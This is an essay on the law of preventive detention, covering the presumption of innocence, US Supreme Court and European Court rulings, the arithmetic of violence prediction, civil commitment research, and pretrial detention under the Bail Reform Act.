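# Preventive detention and the legal limits on restraining people for predicted dangerousness

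## Preventive restraint and the presumption of innocence

Preventive detention is the confinement of a person because officials expect him to do harm, and not as punishment for a crime proved in court. Courts order it for defendants awaiting trial who seem likely to attack someone, for mentally ill people whom doctors think violent, and for some prisoners at the end of their sentences. The broader term "preventive restraint" also covers milder measures imposed for the same reason, such as curfews, electronic tags and orders to live in a particular town. Lawyers have long disagreed about how such powers fit with the presumption of innocence. The disagreement now bears on proposals for a "guardian AI", a system with authority to prevent catastrophes, if necessary by restraining the people it predicts will cause them.

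Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, define preventive detention as detention that does not follow from a conviction and aims to prevent future harm. A prisoner whom the state keeps past the end of his sentence counts, because he is no longer being held for his conviction. The definition is wide enough to cover prisoners of war, non-citizens awaiting deportation, witnesses whose testimony a court needs, people in quarantine, and drunk people whom the police hold for their own safety. Most of the argument over the presumption of innocence concerns a smaller class, people detained to prevent harm they would choose to cause.

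Preventive restraint is an old practice. Blackstone wrote in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that an English sheriff could make anyone enter a recognizance, a bond to keep the king's peace. Under the rules in *Surety for the Peace*, a chapter of an old manual for magistrates, a magistrate could order a man to find sureties if another person swore to being afraid of him. In the United States, Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a case on compulsory vaccination, that officials could sometimes quarantine a traveller who arrived on a ship with yellow fever aboard, even if he seemed perfectly well.

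Klein and Wittes conclude from this kind of history that American law never had a strong rule against preventive detention, so the existing powers are not narrow exceptions to one. Many of the powers are older than the Bill of Rights, and many have shrunk in response to abuses. The statutes also often require the state to prove something besides danger, such as a diagnosable mental illness. The history is a useful corrective, but it cannot show that the powers are just. Klein and Wittes themselves decline to treat the history alone as an argument for detaining terrorism suspects.

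Punishment is imposed for a proved act, and its length depends largely on how bad the act was. Preventive detention is based on a predicted danger and can last as long as the danger does, from a few hours to a lifetime. Arrest on suspicion also concerns a past act, since the police need grounds to believe that the person has already committed an offence, though they need less evidence than a conviction requires. Custody between arrest and trial traditionally served to make sure that the accused appeared in court. Blackstone called it a commitment "only for safe custody" and concluded that magistrates ought to take bail wherever bail would serve the same purpose. Quarantine is meant to prevent future harm, but the danger comes from an infection and not from anything the traveller means to do, so holding him implies nothing about his character.

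### Two readings of the presumption

On the narrow reading, the presumption of innocence is a rule about proof at a criminal trial. The prosecution must prove guilt, and the jury must not infer guilt from the arrest. On the broad reading, it is a rule about how the state must treat anyone who has not been convicted, in or out of court.

The US Supreme Court adopted the narrow reading in a dispute about overcrowding. The Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in Manhattan, opened in August 1975 with 389 rooms, most of them meant for one person. The number of detainees rose faster than planned, so staff put double bunks in many of the rooms, and inmates sued within four months of the jail's opening. Two lower courts reasoned that because people awaiting trial are presumed innocent, the jail could impose on them only the hardships that came with confinement itself or that a "compelling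 necessity" required.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), found no source for that rule in the Constitution. The presumption of innocence, he wrote, "allocates the burden of proof in criminal trials". He added that it may also serve to warn jurors against drawing conclusions from an arrest or from time in custody. The legal encyclopedia entry *Presumption of Innocence* explains that where jurors might convict on something other than the evidence, the judge may have to instruct them on the presumption as well as on reasonable doubt. But Rehnquist held that the presumption "has no application" to the rights of a detainee whose trial has not begun.

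If that is right, detaining a defendant as dangerous does not conflict with the presumption of innocence. The judge makes no finding about whether he committed the crime charged. The prosecution must still prove its case, and the jury may not treat his detention as evidence of guilt.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell v. Wolfish*, wrote that before conviction everyone is presumed both to be innocent of past crimes and to have no present intention of committing another. A forecast that someone will offend directly contradicts the second presumption, so on this reading preventive restraint conflicts with the presumption of innocence however fair the eventual trial is.

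The broad reading need not rule out all preventive detention. Stevens accepted that jail before trial could serve a limited "regulatory" purpose, and evidence can rebut a presumption. Someone who holds the broad reading could therefore accept detention on strong proof that a particular man intends a particular attack, but refuse it for a man who merely resembles people who have attacked others. The narrow reading applies the presumption only at trial, so it gives no protection to people the state detains without ever trying them.

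*Bell* also decided less than later quotations of it suggest. Rehnquist said explicitly that the Court was not concerned with the initial decision to detain. Both sides accepted that the government could hold people to ensure they appeared at trial. They disputed only how it could treat them in detention. The Court did not rule on detaining adult defendants for dangerousness until *United States v. Salerno* (1987).

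### Telling regulation from punishment

An American detainee who cannot rely on the presumption of innocence is still protected by the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty "without due process of law". The Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. Courts have interpreted these words as providing two kinds of protection. Procedural due process governs the steps the state must take before or soon after it confines someone, such as giving notice of the reasons and holding a hearing before a neutral judge. Substantive due process limits the reasons for confinement and its extent, regardless of how the hearing was conducted. A statute that let judges jail people for being left-handed would violate substantive due process even if the hearings met every procedural requirement.

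One substantive limit is that the state may not punish a person it has not convicted. The reach of this limit depends on what counts as punishment, and the usual starting point is *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), a case about citizenship. Francisco Mendoza-Martinez left for Mexico in 1942 to avoid the wartime draft, returned in 1946, and pleaded guilty to draft evasion. A separate statute automatically stripped citizenship from anyone who left the country or stayed away for that purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the forfeiture was punishment, and that Congress could not impose it without a prior criminal trial and its safeguards, including indictment, notice, a jury, counsel, and the power to confront hostile witnesses and summon friendly ones.

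The opinion set out seven questions for deciding whether a measure is penal or regulatory:

- Does it impose a disability or restraint?
- Has history regarded it as a punishment?
- Does it apply only to people who acted knowingly?
- Does it promote retribution and deterrence?
- Is the conduct it applies to already a crime?
- Can it rationally be connected to some purpose other than punishment?
- Is it excessive in relation to that other purpose?

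The justices warned that the answers "may often point in differing directions", and they did not work through the questions in detail. They were convinced that the answers pointed to punishment, but they based the decision on legislative history going back to an 1865 act, whose sponsors had openly called the loss of citizenship a penalty.

In *Bell*, Rehnquist relied mainly on the last two questions. Unless officials have expressly set out to punish, he wrote, the answer will generally depend on whether the restriction has a rational connection to another purpose and whether it is excessive for that purpose. This emphasis helps the state defend preventive detention. The questions of whether detention is a restraint and whether it has historically been treated as punishment almost always count against the state, but the state can always say that detention serves another purpose, protecting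 the public. Only excess is then left to argue about. The distinction between punishment and civil confinement has remained important since, including in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), where the Court classed the confinement of sex offenders after prison as civil.

Richards, in *The Jurisprudence of Prevention* (1989), traced this line of cases back to the law of epidemics. He argued that the Court had carried over three practices from disease control: deference to experts who are not judges, court review after the restriction instead of full review beforehand, and proof of danger by scientific rather than criminal standards. He thought the approach was legitimate as social self-defence but carried a threat of totalitarianism. He conceded that a detainee may care little whether the state has locked him up for punishment or prevention. The legal difference is profound, however, because it determines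 which safeguards he gets.

### The European list

The European Convention on Human Rights starts from a different place. Article 5(1) gives everyone a right to liberty and then allows detention on six grounds only, always under a procedure laid down by law. The full text appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). In summary, the grounds are:

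- (a) detention after conviction by a competent court;
- (b) detention for disobeying a court order, or to make someone fulfil a legal obligation;
- (c) arrest to bring a person before a court on reasonable suspicion of an offence, or when "reasonably considered necessary to prevent his committing an offence" or fleeing afterwards;
- (d) detention of a minor for supervised education, or to bring him before a court;
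- (e) detention to stop the spread of infectious disease, and detention of people of unsound mind, alcoholics, drug addicts and vagrants;
- (f) detention to prevent unauthorised entry to a country, or with a view to deportation or extradition.

None of the six grounds for detention in Article 5(1) covers public safety in general. Johansen (2022) points out in *Towards a More Restrictive Interpretation of the Right to Liberty* that the drafters left it out deliberately. Courts can weigh other Convention rights, such as privacy and free expression, against the public interest, but a detention that fits none of the six grounds breaches the Convention however serious the threat. A European legislature that wants a new form of detention must therefore fit it within one of those grounds, whereas an American legislature can write a statute and defend it as necessary and not excessive.

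The second half of ground (c) looks like the obvious basis for preventive detention, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it narrowly. It does not permit "a policy of general prevention" against people whom the authorities see as dangerous. The authorities must identify a concrete and specific offence, particularly its place, time and victims, and show convincingly that the person would in all likelihood have taken part. The offence must be serious, milder measures must be insufficient, and the detention must end once the risk has passed. These requirements apply only to deprivations of liberty. Lesser restrictions on movement fall under a separate protocol. The difference is one of degree, which gives governments a reason to design restraints that fall just short of a deprivation of liberty.

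Johansen argues that the list of six grounds is no longer closed in practice. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the Court accepted the wartime detention of an Iraqi man, Tarek Hassan, although it acknowledged that his case matched none of them. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), it allowed Danish police to hold football supporters briefly to prevent brawls around a match, with no intention of charging them. Her point about *Hassan* is hard to rebut from the Convention's text, but that exception applies only in international armed conflict. The Danish case loosened ground (c) for short detentions but still required a specific offence, so ground (c) does not cover someone whom officials merely think likely to be violent towards someone at some point.

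### Proof and prediction

American courts use three main standards of proof. In an ordinary civil suit, a party wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which courts use in civil cases where something more important than money is at stake. A criminal conviction requires the highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to assign percentages to the last two.

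Standards of proof are fairly easy to apply to a past event, which either happened or did not. A prediction also involves the probability of future harm, which is separate from how sure the judge is. A judge might be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that a man belongs to a group in which one in five will attack somebody. But no standard of proof determines whether a one-in-five chance makes him dangerous in the legal sense, which means likely enough to do serious enough harm.

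The arithmetic of prediction makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that 1% of a group of 10,000 people would commit a serious act of violence if left at liberty (the base rate). Suppose also that an assessment tool is 90% sensitive (it flags 90 of every 100 people who would commit such an act) and 90% specific (it clears 90 of every 100 who would not).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
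| Would do the harm | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Would not | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The 990 false positives are people whom the tool marks as dangerous but who would have harmed nobody. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who would do the harm, is 90 divided by 1,080, or about 8%. The tool is useful, since a flagged person is roughly eight times as likely to be violent as a person picked at random. But detaining people on the flag alone would confine eleven harmless people for each dangerous one, and an 8% chance is well below "more likely than not".

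The PPV is low mainly because the base rate is low. With the same tool and a base rate of 30%, the flagged group would contain 2,700 true positives and 700 false ones, and the PPV would be about 79%. At a base rate of 1%, the tool would need to be about 99% specific for half of its flags to be correct. This is a practical argument for the European requirement of a specific offence, because evidence that certain men are arranging a fight outside a certain stadium identifies a group with a much higher base rate than any general list of dangerous people.

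Now suppose the state detains all 1,080. Detention prevents any of them from committing the predicted act, so an official reviewing the results can't distinguish the 990 who would not have attacked anyone from the 90 who would have, and all 1,080 appear to have been dangerous. The ten whom the tool cleared by mistake do attack people, and newspapers report those attacks. The only visible errors are therefore failures to detain, and the natural response is to lower the threshold and detain more people.

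Quarantine mostly avoids this problem because the guards can see whether the traveller falls ill within the incubation period. A curfew or an electronic tag partly avoids it because the person still has some opportunity to offend. Full confinement allows no such check. Even if a detainee lives peacefully after release, his conduct is weak evidence about the original forecast, since treatment or ageing may have changed him. To learn how many of the 1,080 were false positives, someone has to release people whom the experts still consider dangerous and count how many offend.

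## Civil commitment since 1966

In 1966 a court ruling forced New York to move 967 patients out of high-security hospitals, although state psychiatrists considered them too dangerous for ordinary wards. Researchers then tracked the patients' behavior. The ruling was the first in a series on civil commitment, the court-ordered confinement of mentally ill and dangerous people outside the criminal process. Judges had long signed commitment orders, but they usually followed the doctors' advice. Between 1966 and 1983 the Supreme Court made dangerousness a legal question, with rules about hearings, proof and length of stay, but it never established that anyone could assess dangerousness reliably.

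### From doctors to judges

Johnnie Baxstrom was 41 when police in Rochester, New York, arrested him for second-degree assault in October 1958. A court sent him to Attica prison for two and a half to three years. In June 1961 doctors found him mentally ill, and the state transferred him to Dannemora, the corrections department's hospital for convicts. His maximum sentence expired that December, but Dannemora kept him because psychiatrists from the Department of Mental Hygiene said he was too dangerous for a civil hospital. Baxstrom wrote his own petition for release in May 1962.

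Baxstrom won nearly four years later, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). The Court relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule that a state must treat people in like situations alike. Other people facing civil commitment in New York could have a jury decide whether they needed confinement, and a court had to rule before the state put a civil patient in a prison hospital. Chief Justice Earl Warren saw no reason to deny a man those protections because his sentence was ending. New York could still hold patients whom it considered dangerous, but only after a court had agreed that they were.

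Steadman (1973), in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, called the benefit to Baxstrom himself debatable. A jury decided that he did not need to be in hospital. He went free in May 1966 and died of epileptic seizures on June 6.

*Jackson v. Indiana* (1972) limited how long a state may hold a defendant because he is unfit for trial. Theon Jackson, a deaf man who could not speak and had the mental ability of a young child, was charged with two robberies totaling nine dollars. Indiana found him unfit for trial and committed him until he became fit. His doctors thought he never would, so the order amounted to confinement for life without a conviction. The Supreme Court held that due process requires "the nature and duration of commitment" to bear a reasonable relation to its purpose. A state may hold an unfit defendant only for the time it reasonably needs to determine whether he is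 likely to become fit in the foreseeable future. If he is not, it must release him or start ordinary commitment proceedings.

Kenneth Donaldson's father had him committed to a Florida state hospital in 1957. Donaldson was held for almost fifteen years, though nobody produced evidence that he had ever been dangerous, and a friend and a halfway house had both offered to take responsibility for him. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held unanimously that mental illness alone does not justify confinement, and that a state may not simply hold a person in custody if he is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. The Court did not decide whether a state could confine a harmless person in order to treat him. It also held that a lawful commitment becomes unlawful once the reason for it no longer exists.

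That last rule matters because the danger often passes quickly. *How dangerousness evolves after court-ordered compulsory psychiatric admission* (2019) followed patients for a year and rated the danger they posed to themselves and others. The share rated dangerous fell from 86% at admission to 36% at six months and 29% at twelve. For danger to others alone, it fell from 47% to 17% in the first six months. However, about 11% of the patients were rated not dangerous at six months and dangerous again at twelve, so a single review would have misjudged them. These are ratings, not counts of violent acts, but they suggest that most indefinite orders will outlast their justification without regular review.

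### How much proof

Frank Addington's case raised the question of how sure a court must be before committing someone. Texas had committed him temporarily seven times between 1969 and 1975, and indefinitely three times. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening to assault his mother, and she petitioned for another indefinite commitment. At a six-day jury trial the state showed that he had delusions, had often threatened his parents, had been involved in several assaults in hospital, and had damaged property. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill and contested only the conclusion of two psychiatrists that he was probably dangerous.

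In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that civil commitment requires clear and convincing evidence. The trial judge had told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence. The Court rejected both Addington's argument for proof beyond a reasonable doubt and the Texas Supreme Court's view that a preponderance, meaning more likely than not, was enough.

Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. A preponderance standard divides it about equally, which suits a dispute over money. But a person committed by mistake loses his liberty and may carry a stigma, and Burger judged this a much greater injury than any harm to the state from a mistaken release. He also worried that a jury might commit someone over "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct", since everyone behaves oddly at some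 point. Under a heavier burden of proof, jurors would understand that they needed more than that. Burger also found it unclear whether the state gained anything from a low standard, because Texas had no interest in confining people who were not ill or not dangerous.

Burger gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Commitment is not punishment, he wrote, and courts had historically reserved that standard for criminal cases. He also argued that a wrongful commitment is easier to correct than a wrongful conviction, because doctors and relatives keep watching the patient. Criminal law accepts that some guilty people will go free in order to protect the innocent, but Burger thought this trade-off made less sense for the mentally ill, because a person who goes without treatment is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma".

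Finally, Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous. A criminal jury decides whether the accused did a particular thing, but a commitment jury has to decide what the facts mean for the future, and it depends on psychiatrists whose opinions rest partly on impressions. If the Constitution required that standard of proof, juries might have to turn away people in desperate need of care.

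The argument from correction is weak on the Court's own record, since Donaldson's doctors had almost fifteen years to notice their mistake. The argument from prediction is also odd, because it treats the unreliability of a forecast as a reason to demand less proof of it. At least eight states had already written the criminal standard into their commitment statutes, which suggests that it was workable. Burger answered only that one state's choice does not show that every state needs the same rule. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures. Burger's point about untreated illness is harder to dismiss, but it supports commitment for a patient's own sake much better than commitment for the safety of others.

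Four years later the Court allowed less proof still for one group. Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket from a Washington department store in 1975, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a mental hospital. After more than a year there he demanded either his release or an ordinary commitment hearing. In *Jones v. United States* (1983) he lost by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the insanity verdict established that Jones had committed a crime and had done so because he was ill. Congress could infer from this that he was still ill and dangerous, even though the crime was not violent. The hospital could therefore keep him until he recovered or ceased to be dangerous, however short his prison sentence would have been. (In *Foucha v. Louisiana*, in 1992, the Court added that a state could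 not hold such a person for dangerousness alone once he was sane.)

Jones's side had cited research showing that psychiatrists predict violence badly. Powell replied that Congress's power did not depend on that research, and that uncertainty among experts was a reason for judges to defer to legislators. In practice, judges were already deferring to psychiatrists. Steadman reported in 1973 that in his study of defendants' fitness for trial, courts agreed with the psychiatrists about 90% of the time, and that other researchers had found much the same in civil cases. He concluded that psychiatrists were in effect still making the decisions. But research from 1969 had found that courts committed significantly fewer people when counsel attended the hearing.

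### What the Baxstrom patients did

A month after the *Baxstrom* ruling, New York began moving the 967 patients from Dannemora and a second secure hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals. The civil hospitals' staff were afraid of them. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza later used hospital files and police records to track what happened to the patients. They looked closely at a sample of 246, made up of a random fifth of the men and all 47 women.

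Over four and a half years, 26 of the 967 Baxstrom patients (2.7%) went back to a secure hospital. About half left the civil hospitals for the community at some point. In a sample of the patients, 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. Of the 121 sampled patients who reached the community, police arrested 21 (17%) over an average of two and a half years, and courts convicted nine. Only three convictions were for felonies: grand larceny, robbery and possession of a dangerous weapon. Steadman wrote that the Baxstrom patients were not "dangerous", "whatever it may mean".

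The psychiatrists' judgments had some value, however. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same two hospitals. Those patients did somewhat better: 6% had a recorded assault, and 12% of those released were arrested again. But they were about ten years older on average, and fewer were ever released. Their age may explain the difference just as well as the psychiatrists' skill does.

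The researchers then tried to predict violence better than the psychiatrists had, using the records of 98 released patients. They counted only violence against people, and included incidents that had led to a return to hospital instead of an arrest. Fourteen patients had been violent. The two facts that best separated them from the rest were being under 50 and scoring at least 5 out of 15 on a scale of past criminality.

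| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 and scoring 5 or more | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 59 | 62 |
| Total | 14 | 84 | 98 |

The rule caught 11 of the 14 violent patients, but its positive predictive value was only 31%. Detaining everyone it flagged would have meant holding more than two nonviolent patients for each violent one. Using the rule would have produced 28 errors, twice as many as predicting that nobody would be violent. The researchers recognized that society would hardly accept the latter strategy, since it prevents no violence. Counting errors is not enough to choose between the two, because a missed assault and a needless detention are different harms.

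Pennsylvania had a similar natural experiment after a federal court ruled in *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971) that the state had been holding patients at Farview, its secure hospital, without proper hearings. The state had to move 586 of them. *The Criminally Insane* (Thornberry and Jacoby, 1979) followed the patients for four years. Of the 438 whose outcomes Monahan later tabulated, about 14% were known to have been violent.

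Both studies are strong evidence that the two states had confined many people in maximum security who did not need it, but weaker evidence about predictions in general. On average, the Baxstrom patients were 47 years old and had spent 14 years in secure hospitals. A doctor who called one of them dangerous in 1952 might have been right at the time. Steadman said that they did not resemble the patients then entering such hospitals, whose average age in his next study was 30. He also denied that his results were a case for closing the hospitals. Half of the patients stayed in civil hospitals, where staff could still restrain them, and the researchers could count only recorded violence.

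Courts do not always treat old age as decisive either. *Civil Commitment at the Expiration of a Prison Sentence* describes a more recent case similar to Baxstrom's, in which a federal court committed an elderly prisoner, convicted of attempted murder in 1985, after his sentence. The First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the finding that he still posed a substantial risk to others and endorsed considering all the circumstances together.

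### The dispute over clinical prediction

By the late 1970s legislatures and courts were asking clinicians for more predictions. Dangerousness had become a common ground for commitment, and in *Tarasoff* (1976) California's highest court had given therapists a duty to protect people whom their patients threatened. Monahan (1981) reviewed the evidence for practising clinicians in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*. He concluded from the best studies that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of every three predictions of violence. He limited this conclusion to predictions over several years about people in institutions who were mentally ill and had already been violent. He also warned clinicians about illusory correlations, in which they associate a sign with violence although the data show no connection, and noted that extra information can make a prediction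 worse.

The Supreme Court heard the one-in-three figure within two years. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, it had to find that he would probably commit further violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered hypothetical questions, and one put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the justices that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times in three.

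In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), decided a week after *Jones*, the Court allowed the testimony, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Justice Byron White wrote that excluding it would be like trying to "disinvent the wheel", because so much law already depended on such predictions. He noted that the Association had claimed only that psychiatrists were wrong most of the time, not always, and that the defence could call its own experts and leave the jury to sort good testimony from bad. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that jurors tend to believe a doctor who claims certainty. White's reasoning is difficult to defend as a view of evidence, because cross-examination can expose a careless expert but can't give a jury knowledge that the whole profession lacks.

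Monahan's figure came from long-term forecasts, while most commitment decisions concern the next few days or weeks. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, tested clinicians' predictions in a psychiatric emergency department in Pittsburgh. They matched each of 357 patients whom staff expected to be violent with a patient of similar age, race and sex who had caused no such concern. For six months they interviewed the patients and people who knew them, and checked official records. They found that 53% of the patients who had worried staff were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians did better than chance with men, even after the researchers allowed for past violence. They did no better than chance with women, apparently because they underestimated how often women would be violent.

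When researchers asked people directly, they found that 36% of the patients whom nobody had worried about had been violent, so the Baxstrom and Dixon files must have missed a good deal of violence. The true share of dangerous patients in those groups was probably higher than 14% or 20%, though nobody can now say how much higher.

Researchers built scoring tools to replace or guide clinical judgment. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples totalling 24,827 people. For tools that predict violence, the typical positive predictive value was 41%, meaning that more than half of the people flagged were not found to have been violent afterwards. The tools were much better at identifying safe people, since 91% of those classed as low risk were not violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that such scores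 alone could not justify detention.

Rates of violence after discharge vary widely with the population and the follow-up period. *Does compulsory community treatment for discharged forensic hospital patients work?*, a 2025 review, collects follow-ups of patients who left hospital without supervision. Among 6,520 patients discharged from Swedish psychiatric hospitals between 1973 and 2009, 40% were later convicted of a violent offence. In another Swedish study, of 2,248 patients from forensic hospitals, which treat mentally ill offenders, 6.9% committed new violence within one year and 10.9% within two. With the imaginary tool from the earlier example, which is much better than any real one, about 86% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 40%, but only about 52% at 10.9%. A court therefore learns very little from hearing that a patient is "high risk" unless it also knows the period and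 the comparison group.

Half a century after *Baxstrom*, the best predictors in the second Swedish study were earlier violent crime and being male, both of which a clerk could find in a patient's file.

### Wider commitment in America, narrower in England

Doctors and courts commit far more people than these forensic studies cover. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, estimate that there are about 1.2 million involuntary hospitalisations a year in the United States. The annual rate per head is close to the rate of imprisonment in state and federal prisons, and the number of hospitalisations has grown three times as fast as the population since 2011.

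American policy is moving towards still wider use of civil commitment. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, which favours committing mentally ill people who endanger themselves or others, or who live on the streets and cannot look after themselves. It directs the Attorney General to try to overturn court rulings and end court-supervised settlements that impede this policy, and offers states help in adopting more flexible commitment standards. The order cannot itself commit anyone, since state law governs most commitments, and *O'Connor* and *Addington* still bind the states.

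Several states had already begun loosening their commitment standards. California's Senate Bill 43, passed in 2023, extended the category of "gravely disabled" people to those who cannot keep themselves safe or obtain necessary medical care, and to those with severe addictions. In 2025, New York added to its law that a person may be at risk of serious harm because illness prevents him from meeting basic needs such as food, shelter or medical care. Oregon loosened its standard the same year. The California and New York changes mainly concern people who neglect themselves. They are consistent with *O'Connor*, which protects only people who can survive safely in freedom, and they require doctors to predict decline, which is often already visible, instead of violence.

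England and Wales, by contrast, are raising the threshold for detention. Two doctors and a specially approved professional, usually a social worker, can detain a patient without going to court first, and a tribunal reviews the detention afterwards. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law that October, requires a risk of serious harm before detention. The people deciding must separately consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would come, which the word "dangerous" often leaves unclear. The Act also halves the first period of detention for treatment, from six months to three, and stops that form of detention for autism or a learning disability alone. The government expects to take about ten years to bring all of this into force.

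### The patients on whom doctors disagree

Widening commitment mostly affects patients whose cases are borderline, the group that Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. An emergency doctor there can commit a person for up to five days without a judge, but a longer stay needs a court order. In the study, 63% of the hospitalisations ended within the five days, so doctors rather than judges decided most cases, much as they had before 1966.

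Doctors presumably hospitalise sicker patients, so comparing hospitalised patients with those sent home would not isolate the effect of hospitalisation. The researchers instead used differences between doctors. The strictest 5% of doctors hospitalised at least 93% of the people they evaluated, and the most lenient 5% hospitalised at most 64%. Emergency doctors generally take the next case on the list, so whether a patient sees a strict or a lenient doctor is close to chance. The researchers measured each doctor's strictness from the doctor's other cases, and compared patients who came to the same hospital on similar shifts. If patients seen by strict doctors fared worse, the extra hospitalisations were the likely cause.

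The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals, from June 2014 to the end of 2023. About 43% of the patients were "judgment calls", people whom some of the doctors would have committed and others would have released. If released, an estimated 3.3% of this group would have faced a violent crime charge within three months. Hospitalisation nearly doubled that risk, raising it by 2.6 percentage points. It also nearly doubled the risk of death from suicide or overdose, raising it by 1.0 point from 1.1%.

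Some doctors would have confined these people as a danger to themselves or others, yet without confinement only about 3.3% would have faced a violent charge in the next three months. Much violence never leads to charges, as the earlier Pittsburgh study showed, and about half of the referrals did not mention danger to others. Even so, few of the borderline patients seem to have been about to commit a serious attack.

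It is less clear why a hospital stay would make things worse. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, about 19% of what employed patients had been earning, and more of them used homeless shelters. They were no more likely than released patients to use outpatient care. The researchers could not test other explanations, such as medical debt or the effect of living among very disturbed patients.

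deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, attacked the two assumptions on which the method depends: that chance assigns patients to doctors, and that a doctor affects a patient's later life only by deciding whether to hospitalise him. On the first, Emanuel and colleagues have a fair answer. Patients' recorded traits predicted whether they were hospitalised but not how strict a doctor they met, although no such test can rule out differences that nobody recorded. The second assumption is impossible to test, as they admit. They point out that different doctors take over on the ward, but a strict emergency doctor might also talk to patients differently or make worse referrals for those he releases. If so, meeting a strict doctor would still be harmful, but hospitalisation might not be the whole reason.

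The finding depends on the method, because a simple comparison of hospitalised and released patients shows no significant difference in either outcome. It also comes from one county with a high commitment rate, where a former patient shot nine people at a psychiatric hospital in 2012, killing two. In a county that commits fewer people, the patients about whom doctors disagree would be sicker and might benefit from commitment. The study also cannot measure how commitment affects patients whom every doctor would commit.

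Welle, who works for Allegheny County's human services department, told MindSite News that abolishing emergency commitment would be "a tragic conclusion" to draw, though he thought the county should "dial back" its use (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, 2025). The county's *Assisted Outpatient Treatment* describes a milder power, under which a court can order treatment for someone who continues to live at home. People are not jailed for ignoring the order. The petitioner must show that refusing treatment contributed to a hospitalisation in the past year, or led to serious violence, threats or attempts in the past four years.

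## Detention before trial since 1984

Civil commitment applies only to people with a mental disorder. Until 1984, federal judges outside the District of Columbia could restrict other adults awaiting trial only to make sure they came to court, except in capital cases. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets a judge jail a defendant before trial because he is likely to harm someone.

### Bail as a guarantee of appearance

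The best-known statement of the older rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Stack v. Boyle* (1951). Federal prosecutors in California had charged twelve people with conspiring to violate the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The trial court set bail at $50,000 each, although the maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. To justify such a high figure, the prosecutors showed only that four other people convicted under the same Act in New York had forfeited their bail, and they offered no evidence connecting those four with the twelve.

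Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that bail exists to make sure the accused stands trial, and that bail set higher than that purpose reasonably requires is "excessive" under the Eighth Amendment. He added that without a right to bail, the presumption of innocence "would lose its meaning". The Court rejected this broad reading of the presumption 28 years later in *Bell*. Justice Robert Jackson suspected that the lower courts had chosen an amount that would keep Communists in jail. He accepted that some defendants would flee if released, and called that risk "the price of our system of justice".

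Jackson also said that a defendant was not entitled to bail set at an amount he could afford. A judge who privately thought a defendant dangerous could therefore set an ordinary-looking sum that the defendant could not pay. *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates* (Austin, 2017) recounts that the Bail Reform Act of 1966 reduced the use of money bail in federal courts and kept the likelihood of appearance at trial as the only consideration. Critics objected that judges had to ignore danger, and in 1981 a Justice Department task force recommended letting judges deny bail on clear and convincing evidence that a defendant was dangerous.

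The U.S. Supreme Court first approved pretrial detention for dangerousness in a case about children. Gregory Martin was 14 when New York police arrested him one night in December 1977. He and two others had allegedly hit a youth on the head with a loaded gun and taken his jacket and sneakers, and Martin lied to the police about where he lived. State law allowed a judge to detain a juvenile if there was a "serious risk" that he would commit a crime before his next court date. Martin was detained under this law for 15 days and eventually sentenced to two years' probation. In *Schall v. Martin* (1984), the Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

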